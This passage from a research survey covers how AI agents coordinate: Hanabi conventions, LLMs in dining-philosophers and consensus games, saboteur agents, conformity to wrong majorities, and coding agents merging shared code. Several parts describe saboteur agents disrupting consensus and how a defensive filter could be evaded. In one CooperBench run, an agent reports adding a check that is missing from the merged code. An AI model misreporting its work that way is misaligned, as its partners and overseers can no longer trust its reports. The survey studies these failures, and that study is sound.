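Designers can repeat the procedure to train further levels, each of which interprets past actions as if the previous level had taken them. In Hanabi, the first level used no conventions and scored 20.85 in cross-play. The fourth level scored 23.76, while Other-Play scored 21.77 with the same kind of network. When paired with a program trained to imitate human players, the fourth level scored 16.76 and Other-Play scored 8.55. The theoretical guarantee that independent training runs reach the same policy holds only if players take turns. If players move simultaneously, designers must impose an artificial order, and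 their choice of order can change the result.

### Training with varied partners or varied actions

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that it will cope with new ones. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) describes six versions. In one, a main agent maximises its total score with all its partners, and each partner maximises its score with the main agent. In another, the partners practise only with themselves, which probably keeps them more independent.

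The lever game shows a weakness in this approach. If the partners learned by self-play, each pulls a lever that gives a reward of 1, so an agent that trains with them will never learn to pull the lever that gives 0.9. Hu and colleagues tried population training for Hanabi while developing Other-Play, and it did not produce high cross-play scores. In the kitchen tasks of *OvercookedV2*, a population method called fictitious co-play scored between 1 and 46 in cross-play, depending on the layout, while self-play agents scored between 145 and 195 with their own partners.

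A simpler change, increasing the entropy bonus, worked much better in Hanabi. Training methods often include a small bonus for entropy, or randomness in an agent's choices, so that the agent keeps exploring. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy breaks no symmetry. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action. With a bonus weight of 0.01, two-player Hanabi agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, the best cross-play result at the time. In four-player games, the same change raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10.

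The method fails when coordination needs precision. Forkel and colleagues changed the cat-and-dog game so that removing the barrier reduced the reward by 8, leaving 2. With enough randomness to stop the agents from inventing a code, Bob sometimes guessed wrong even after seeing the animal, so Alice learned to quit for a reward of 1. In another card game, Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn to play.

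### What cross-play leaves out

Cross-play usually pairs agents that differ only in their random seeds, so its scores could be misleading about how well agents play with unfamiliar partners. To test this, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of Other-Play for the game Yokai, varying details that two programmers might choose differently. They discarded the 11 that could not play well even with their own partners. Among the rest, pairs from the same version scored 4.89 on average and pairs from different versions 4.85, so the usual test was not misleading here. However, they tried only one method in one game and wrote all the versions themselves.

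The test looks much less adequate when the partner used a different method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired Hanabi agents with two kinds of human-like partner. One kind learned from a large collection of games between people, and the other was a program that follows written conventions human players agree on before a game.

Chirra and colleagues also tested a new way of making agents. They asked a language model to write a program that would play well with partners it had never met. The model had two hours to run its program in self-play and revise it, and the finished program then played without further help. In some conditions, the model also received the written conventions. The table gives a selection of the scores:

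| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
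| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program, conventions supplied | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents in the first row coordinate almost perfectly with each other but badly with everyone else, because their training leads them all to the same conventions, which are not the ones people use. The network in the last row combines the two approaches. It was trained in self-play and rewarded for matching the program's moves. When paired with the convention-following bot, it scored higher than the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

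The written programs also did well in the kitchen tasks. On each of the six layouts, the best of four models scored between 137 and 218 in cross-play, while none of the four standard methods in the main comparison scored above 112. Some of these layouts require partners to work out a convention as they play, which earlier zero-shot methods do not support. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together.

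Separate runs of a language model share what the model learned from its training text, so they are less independent than networks trained from scratch. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the tasks. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and the programs also coordinated on two new ones. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the coordination, but this shared knowledge may still have helped.

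### Language models that choose for themselves

Language models have been less reliable when they choose each action directly. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on nine small games, including the one with the cat and the dog. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed often in seven of the nine, even when each played with a copy of itself.

In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as naturally meaning cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning dog. Gemini's reasoning described the choice as arbitrary. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of games, but in only 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It apparently expected the copy to find the same meaning natural, but its own choices were too inconsistent for that to work.

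Other-Play assumes that names carry no shared meaning, but language models try to use them. This sometimes helps, and in one game models agreed on a code by matching letters and numbers in order. However, alphabetical order is a fragile basis for a convention because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German. In another game, agents could pull the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or one marked with a big red arrow. Both choices were reasonable, and the models did not consistently prefer either.

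Hayler and colleagues also gave both agents the same written advice to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. This reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the agents too cautious in games where they could have established a convention by playing.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chirra and colleagues, although some researchers worked on both papers. One difference is that Hayler and colleagues' models had only one attempt at any program they wrote, whereas Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision mattered. In some of their runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote imaginary partners to test its program against. Chirra and colleagues also used newer models, but newer models do not always choose better for themselves. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

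### Two sets of driving rules

Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when each agent has learned a different convention. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A separate model described the scene in words, and each driver model chose an action such as "move to right lane".

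The two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without the fine-tuning blocked it in only 2 of 40. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. Hammond and colleagues report no test of two models fine-tuned on the *same* country's rules, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of conflicting conventions from any harm done by the fine-tuning itself. Conflicting conventions are still the more likely explanation, since the models often disagreed about which side to move to.

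The experiment shows that training an agent to follow local rules can make it worse at coordinating with an agent from elsewhere. It is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail, because the researchers deliberately chose opposite rules and, as they note, real driving involves complex sensors and continuous control.

### The collaboration gap

The drivers had to rely on conventions they already knew. The language models in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) could talk for up to 50 turns, but many still worked together badly.

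Two agents had to find a route through a maze of six by six squares. Each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed every square. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze however they liked. A separate model then extracted the route from their conversation. If the shortest route has *a* moves and the agents stop *b* moves from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so stopping two moves short on an eight-move route earns 0.75.

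The researchers tested 32 models in three ways: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of themselves. Half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps, and nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. The size of the drop varied widely. Pairs of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) tended to have the largest drops. The comparison between pairs and lone models isn't quite equal, because a lone model could review its whole route before answering, while a pair had to agree on one move at a time. All 32 models are now well behind the best available.

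Some pairs failed because they never agreed on what their words meant. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave each square's row first and the other gave its column first. Neither noticed, because the start and goal, (1,1) and (5,5), look the same in either order. Farrell and Rabin assume a shared language, which rules out this kind of misunderstanding.

The scores of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 usually opened by defining its coordinates, listing the squares it could see and asking about the rest. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 tended to copy its style and plan only a step or two ahead. Two weak models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each scored higher when paired with a copy of themselves than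 with each other.

Davidson and colleagues used this to design a remedy called relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the scores of two weak models. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it could not give them the route. Bringing o3 into a conversation between weak models later helped less the longer they had already talked.

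The opening message apparently worked by giving both agents a common way to describe the maze. For a known task, a designer could put a shared format in both agents' instructions. Davidson and colleagues doubt this would be enough in general, because nobody can prepare a format for every situation or force agents with different owners to use it.

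## Experiments in which language models share resources or must agree

The maze agents often failed because they never agreed on how to describe what they saw. Language models can also fail to coordinate when the rules are clear and every agent wants the same outcome. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) showed this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers problem, in which each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. *DPBench* compares messages, a fixed rule and prediction as ways to coordinate on this task.

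### Language models at the philosophers' table

Each of the five philosophers was a separate copy of the same model. At every step it could see who held the two forks beside it and could pick up either fork, put down whatever it held, or wait. A philosopher with both forks ate automatically and then put them down. The instructions included an explanation of deadlock and three goals: to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. Each run lasted up to 30 steps.

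If all five pick up their left forks in the first step, nobody can eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari recorded a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and nobody held two, although a philosopher could still have put one down. They also counted runs that stalled until time ran out. In the main version, everyone acted at once and nobody could send messages:

| Player | Deadlocks, all acting at once | Meals per step, all acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
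|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.30 | 0% |

Random players deadlocked least because they rarely all reach in the same direction, whereas copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same description. But three of the models ate about 50% more meals than the random players. The difference in deadlocks between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance, because GPT-5.2 played only 20 runs.

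Taking turns prevented deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better because it waited too often. Waiting made up about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many of its runs timed out.

### Messages, a rule and prediction on the same task

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
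|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| A rule about which fork to pick up first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| A memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |

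With a single round of messages, the philosophers announce their plans simultaneously and cannot reply before acting. With three rounds, a philosopher that hears a neighbour announce a conflicting plan can change its own and tell the others. Philosophers given three rounds followed their announced plans 76% of the time. The single round may also have failed because philosophers did not see their neighbours' messages until after they had acted. In the published prompt for that condition, each philosopher has to give its message and action in the same reply.

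Under the rule, even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that misses it waits without a fork, so the five can never all hold one fork each. Every run under this rule produced 22 meals in 30 steps, the most of any condition with five philosophers. Of the five conditions that nearly or completely eliminated deadlock, it also distributed meals least evenly.

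The philosophers advised to predict what their neighbours would do were also advised to wait if everyone seemed likely to grab at once. Waiting is part of the solution, so the advice did not test prediction alone. Philosophers that reasoned identically would all wait and then all grab together. But copies of a language model usually reply slightly differently, and that may have been enough to let some go first.

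Three rounds of messages took four to five times as many calls to the model, while the rule and the advice needed no extra calls. For a known task with a single designer, the rule was the best choice because it produced the most meals without adding calls. It requires every philosopher to have a number and follow the same rule, which is harder to arrange among agents with different owners.

These comparisons cover one model, with 20 runs for most of the changes and 30 for the unchanged version. A change that produced no deadlocks in 20 runs could still have a true deadlock rate as high as 16%, so 20 runs are too few to rank the successful changes by how well they prevent deadlock. The difference between any of them and the 90% deadlock rate is far too large to be luck.

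### Why ten philosophers deadlocked less than five

With ten philosophers at the table, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%, although larger groups usually find coordination harder. A deadlock here requires every philosopher to be stuck at once, and in a larger group it is more likely that at least one does something different.

By a rough calculation, independent choices would produce a drop of about the observed size. A 7.4% chance of deadlock at each step gives a 90% chance over 30 steps. If philosophers choose independently, the chance that all ten are stuck is about the chance that two separate groups of five are stuck at once, which is 0.074², or 0.55% per step and about 15% over 30 steps. The ten philosophers therefore need not have coordinated any better than five, and several could have been stuck for long periods without the run counting as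 a deadlock.

### Newer models and a misleading score

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), tested newer models that took turns in a random order. Each philosopher had only five turns, and a meal took at least three of them. The score gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and up to 0.5 for meals, with small deductions for uneven sharing and idling:

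| Model | Deadlocks | Meals per run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |

In the dining philosophers problem, Mistral's agents scored almost as well as the best, although none of them ate a meal. The score was based on avoiding deadlock, a safety condition that agents can meet without accomplishing anything. Using the same score to train a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, produced no significant improvement.

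Taking turns lets later philosophers see which forks are taken, but this helps only if they act on it. If four have already picked up their left forks, the fifth sees a free fork on the left and a taken one on the right. Picking up the free one completes the deadlock. GPT-5.2 had no deadlocks when taking turns in the earlier experiment, but the follow-up doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse, because it used different instructions and much shorter runs.

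In *TraceFix* (2026), a language model writes the rules for a group of agents. Given seven philosophers, it produced a correct ordering rule on its first attempt, so the failures do not come from ignorance of the solution. Writing one rule for everybody is easier than choosing an action while other agents choose theirs, because the model writing it does not have to coordinate with anyone.

### Agreeing on a number when nothing is at stake

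*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied agents that had nothing to compete for, unlike the philosophers, who competed for scarce forks. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw all the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

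Ordinary programs could easily agree after one exchange if each announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest. Adopting the highest would work equally well, so the agents, like the drivers on the unmarked road, must all choose the same rule.

Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, so liveness failures were much more common than safety failures.

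Warning agents about possible saboteurs made it harder for them to agree. In half of the runs, the instructions said that some agents might be malicious, although none were. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of the runs with the warning and 75.4% of those without it, and took about half as long to agree without it. This may be because suspicious agents are slower to accept one another's proposals or to vote to stop. Adding a security warning to every agent's instructions may therefore make agreement slower and less likely even when there is no attack.

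Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four real saboteurs to eight honest agents. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The saboteurs mostly kept the group from settling on any result, and rarely got it to settle on an invalid one. They did this even though the rules barred them from telling different agents different things. The study covers two small models from one family and one type of saboteur, with 25 runs per setting.

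### Discarding extreme values

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a similar game against the Byzantine bound, N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number of agents and B is the number of saboteurs. With the 15 honest agents used, the bound allows up to seven saboteurs. All the agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The honest agents saw only the previous round's numbers and had instructions to move towards the bulk of them. The saboteurs tried to split the group by pushing some agents up and others down.

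The honest agents often failed to agree even when the number of saboteurs was well within the bound. With four saboteurs, they agreed in 50%, 30% and 0% of runs as the model's randomness increased across three settings. The researchers then added a short program that removed the B highest and B lowest numbers before the model received the rest, as in trimmed averaging. Agreement rose to 100%, 100% and 90% at the same settings.

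The failures without the filter do not contradict the theorem, which establishes only that some procedure guarantees agreement within the bound. A language model told to move towards the bulk of the proposals is following its own procedure, which the theorem does not show to work.

The filter also kept working with more than seven saboteurs, which does not contradict the theorem either. The bound assumes the worst possible saboteurs, and these were far from that. They did not know about the filter, and they proposed extreme numbers, which it removes. Anand and Pappas warn that subtler saboteurs could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. The proof for trimmed averaging covers subtle saboteurs too, but it does not apply here because the model chose the next number freely instead of averaging.

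A designer doesn't need to know exactly how many saboteurs there are. With no saboteurs, removing the six highest and six lowest numbers also produced agreement in all ten runs, compared with six out of ten without the filter. Removing that many leaves only a few numbers from the middle, so every agent sees a narrow range and has little to disagree about.

Many of these checks used only ten runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found that set-ups that should have performed equally on a customer-service test differed by up to 18 percentage points by chance. The improvement from 30% to 100% is much larger than that, but many reported gains from coordination are not.

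### Agreeing and taking different roles

Stronger models do much better at simple agreement. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, placed copies of a model in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, where each could exchange messages only with its neighbours. In the consensus task, all had to end up choosing 0 or all choosing 1. The other tasks required agents to end up in different roles:

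- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
- **Colouring:** each agent joins a group that none of its neighbours is in.
- **Matching:** neighbours pair up until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- **Vertex cover:** some agents become coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with no coordinator to spare.

The table gives the share of networks that four of the ten models solved completely:

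| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99% | 86% | 5% | 12% | 22% |

Agreeing on one of two values is easier than agreeing on one of up to sixteen starting numbers, and copies of a model that already favour the same digit can succeed with hardly any discussion. The same tendency to think alike hurts agents when neighbours have to choose differently, as it did for the philosophers. In the transcripts, some agents agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling anyone.

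Performance fell as networks grew, and with 100 agents Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost nothing. This is partly because of the scoring, which counts the whole network as failing if one agent is wrong. If each agent independently got its part right 99% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 85% of the time and a network of 100 only 37%.

### Coordinating over thousands of steps

The tasks described so far consisted only of coordination. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) studies coordination within a long survival game called ALEM, where teams of three explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some targets need two or three agents to act in the same step, and others need one agent to start a job and another to finish it soon afterwards. The game scores these joint tasks separately from ordinary progress.

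The 13 models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward for joint tasks, about the same as agents that had trained in the game for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 had the second-best score for ordinary progress, 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% on joint tasks, less than some much smaller models. It had also deadlocked more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the dining philosophers task. These are only two tasks, but both suggest that skill at working alone does not fully carry over to working with others.

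Without messages, Gemini's score for joint tasks fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Reducing its reasoning to the lowest setting cut the joint score to 9.7%, and removing its private notes cut it to 13.1%. Its messages often proposed a shared target, gave a teammate a job or fixed a time to act. Agents in ALEM can build a plan over many exchanges and usually recover from a bad start, whereas the dining philosophers fail in the first step if they all reach to the same side.

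Tessera and colleagues also combined different models in six teams. All six scored lower on joint tasks than the same models did when each worked with copies of itself, by an average of 3.3 points. Most of the mixed teams made slightly better ordinary progress, so the lower joint scores do not simply reflect worse play overall. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may communicate or plan in incompatible ways.

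### Agreement on a wrong answer

A group can also agree perfectly and be wrong, because consensus doesn't require the agreed value to be true. This matters when agents are answering a question about the world, though not in the number game, where any starting number is acceptable.

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. If four of them copy the first, all five always agree, but they are right only 80% of the time, no more often than one agent alone.

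Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured this tendency in four small models. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read answers attributed to six peers, and then answered again. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were divided, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, and reasons might have helped a model recognise a correct answer. Results varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when the peers were unanimously wrong, while Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4%.

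Other models and questions gave much lower figures. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), 12 models faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, and followed them 13.3% of the time on average. Asking the models to reason first halved this to 6.7%. Models also followed peers from their own group more often, although the groups were arbitrary. A model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from that group 16.4% of the time and one from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

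Llama 3.2 3B was the most easily swayed model in that experiment, following the wrong majority 40.8% of the time. Anand and Pappas used the same model, and it often failed to agree on a number even without saboteurs, so being easily swayed evidently did not make it good at reaching agreement. This is a reason to treat agreement on a wrong answer as a separate failure with its own test. A benchmark that checks only whether agents agree will count a wrong agreement as a success, and some remedies for disagreement make this failure worse. More discussion helped Gemini's philosophers, but *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of seven agents that start out unsure and almost evenly split, then confidently agree on the wrong answer after three rounds of discussion.

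### Scoring answers before accepting them

Trimming extreme values is no use against wrong answers to a maths problem, because the correct answer may be the largest number anyone proposes. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the idea to tasks with checkable answers by having agents discard answers that look wrong. Their method, self-anchored consensus, works like this:

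1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores theirs in the same way.
3. It discards up to F neighbours' answers, starting with the lowest-scored and only if they score below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours that the designer wants to allow for.
4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of those that remain, and the agents repeat the process for a set number of rounds.

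An earlier method relied on the confidence that each sender reported, so a saboteur could gain influence just by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues compared this method with self-anchored consensus on mathematics competition problems, using four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three saboteurs that gave wrong answers with full confidence. The honest agents started with every answer right, but after six rounds their accuracy was 10% under the earlier method and 93% under self-anchored consensus.

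These agents would have done even better if they had ignored all the others. Discussion helped more in groups that mixed stronger and weaker honest agents. In one such group of seven, with a single saboteur, the weaker agents' accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 43% to 60%, and the stronger agents' from 68% to 71%. Six rounds of discussion among seven agents take 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers alone. The network also needs enough links for good answers to keep spreading after agents discard some of what they receive.

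The researchers proved that, in a suitably connected network, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee depends on its judgement. An agent that is confidently wrong may give correct answers low scores, discard them, and remain wrong however many reliable neighbours it has.

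## Experiments with coding agents working on the same code

Shared code is a good test for decentralised agents because programmers already have a standard way to work separately and combine the results. Each agent edits its own copy of a program. A version-control system, usually Git, then merges the copies, and automated tests check whether the merged program does everything it should. These tests determine success, so nobody has to judge how well the agents seemed to cooperate.

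If both agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a textual conflict for somebody to resolve. It is harder to notice when two edits merge cleanly but don't work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores each price after its first look-up, and changes the existing update function to delete the stored price whenever the database price changes. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each edit works alone. After the merge, the program looks up a price of 100 and B's function lowers it to 80, but the program still shows 100 because B's function doesn't delete the stored price. Neither agent knew what the other was adding.

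### One agent against two

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature, and a task counted as a success only if the merged program passed the tests for both. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features were compatible. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflicted, so agents that ignored each other were likely to make conflicting changes.

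The two agents worked at the same time and could not see each other's code. Either could send a message at any moment, and it appeared automatically in the other's next prompt. Afterwards the researchers tried an ordinary merge, then one that kept both sides of any conflict, and then a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. For comparison, they had a single agent build both features, and they also ran the pairs without messages:

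| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs of the two best models succeeded about a quarter of the time, a little over half as often as one agent doing all the work. As in the maze experiment in *The Collaboration Gap*, agents that did a task well alone did not always do it well with a partner. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

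Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts but not failures. When only an ordinary merge was used, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%. When the other two merging methods were used as well, the rate was 28% with or without messages, because the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that simple tools could resolve.

In one failed pair, both agents had to add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same group, and the other reversed the order. The agents exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both options to its own copy. It reported that the first option treated "CA" and "ca" as different by default, and neither agent noticed that the specification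 required the opposite.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate where to edit but neglect what the code should do. The researchers' prompt probably contributed to this, because it repeatedly instructed agents to prevent merge conflicts by dividing files into exact line ranges and emphasised agreeing on a design much less.

### Wrong expectations, broken promises and unanswered questions

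The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if the partner were not doing it. In one case, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where it would put the related code. A then wrote its own part as if B's code would not be there. A failed to predict B's change, although it had all the information it needed to do so.

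Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy, so it had no way to find out. In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated badly. For example, one asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both carried on with different assumptions.

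These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted each run, and one failure can have several causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange that is hard to assign to a single category. Agent A warned B that adding A's section to B's copy would create a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part, and did. The merged program kept B's incorrect version of A's code. Zhu told Stanford HAI that the agents' fluent English often hid such failures.

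### A newer model and a lead agent

In May 2026, the CooperBench team reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5. Pairs of peers could now fetch each other's code through a shared Git repository. The team also tried pairs in which one agent was the lead and the other a member:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two peers sharing a repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
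| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and two peers had shrunk from about 20 percentage points to 5. The model had changed, but agents could also now see each other's code, which may explain some of the improvement. Gaps of about 5 points on some 650 tasks are also close to what chance could produce.

Access to each other's code caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of the peer pairs, both agents finished with identical programs because each had pulled in the other's work, and they lost the solution to one of the two features. As can happen in consensus, the agents reached agreement without satisfying validity, since the program they shared was not what the owners had asked for.

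According to the CooperBench project's documentation, the two agents in the lead-and-member version share a task list and a scratchpad folder that both can read and write. An agent claims a task in a single indivisible step, so two agents cannot claim the same one. The member finishes its feature and stops. The lead then adds the member's code to its own, reruns the tests and submits one program.

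The team tested these features by removing them one at a time on 50 tasks. The full version passed 31. Without the scratchpad, agents passed 15 of 46, and without the task list they passed 20 of 48. Removing either a set of extra tools or an automatic refresh lowered the number passed by one. Removing a written protocol raised the number passed to 35, which may be chance. Removing the protocol also saved time the lead had spent reminding the member to mark items as done.

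Using a lead partly restores a central controller, since one agent decides what goes into the final program. In the median task, the lead worked for another 2 minutes 12 seconds after the member stopped, so the pair was slower than a single agent. If the lead combined the code badly, no other agent could repair it. In 87% of this version's failures, the submitted program was so broken that no tests could run.

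### Agents with different owners

CooperBench agents know they are teammates, whereas *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose owners make separate requests and may not know about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of tasks, and one program can meet both requests in a pair.

In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together. In one pair, agent A makes a security scanner recognise a type of network switch, and agent B makes the scanner choose software labels according to the hardware it recognises. B's code must therefore look for the switch under the exact name that A's code produces. The researchers kept a complementary pair only if the two reference solutions passed the joint test together but neither passed it alone.

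In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash. One pair concerns a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. A's owner wants stricter rules that reject accented letters and words such as "True". B's owner wants an option to accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar". One function can do both, but the obvious solutions rewrite the same lines. Each reference solution had to pass its own tests, a merge of the two had to fail, and a version that combined them properly had to pass.

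The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Cost is the amount of text the agents read and wrote, weighted by price, with one agent handling both requests set at 1:

| Arrangement | Contradictory: passed | Cost | Complementary: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
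| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
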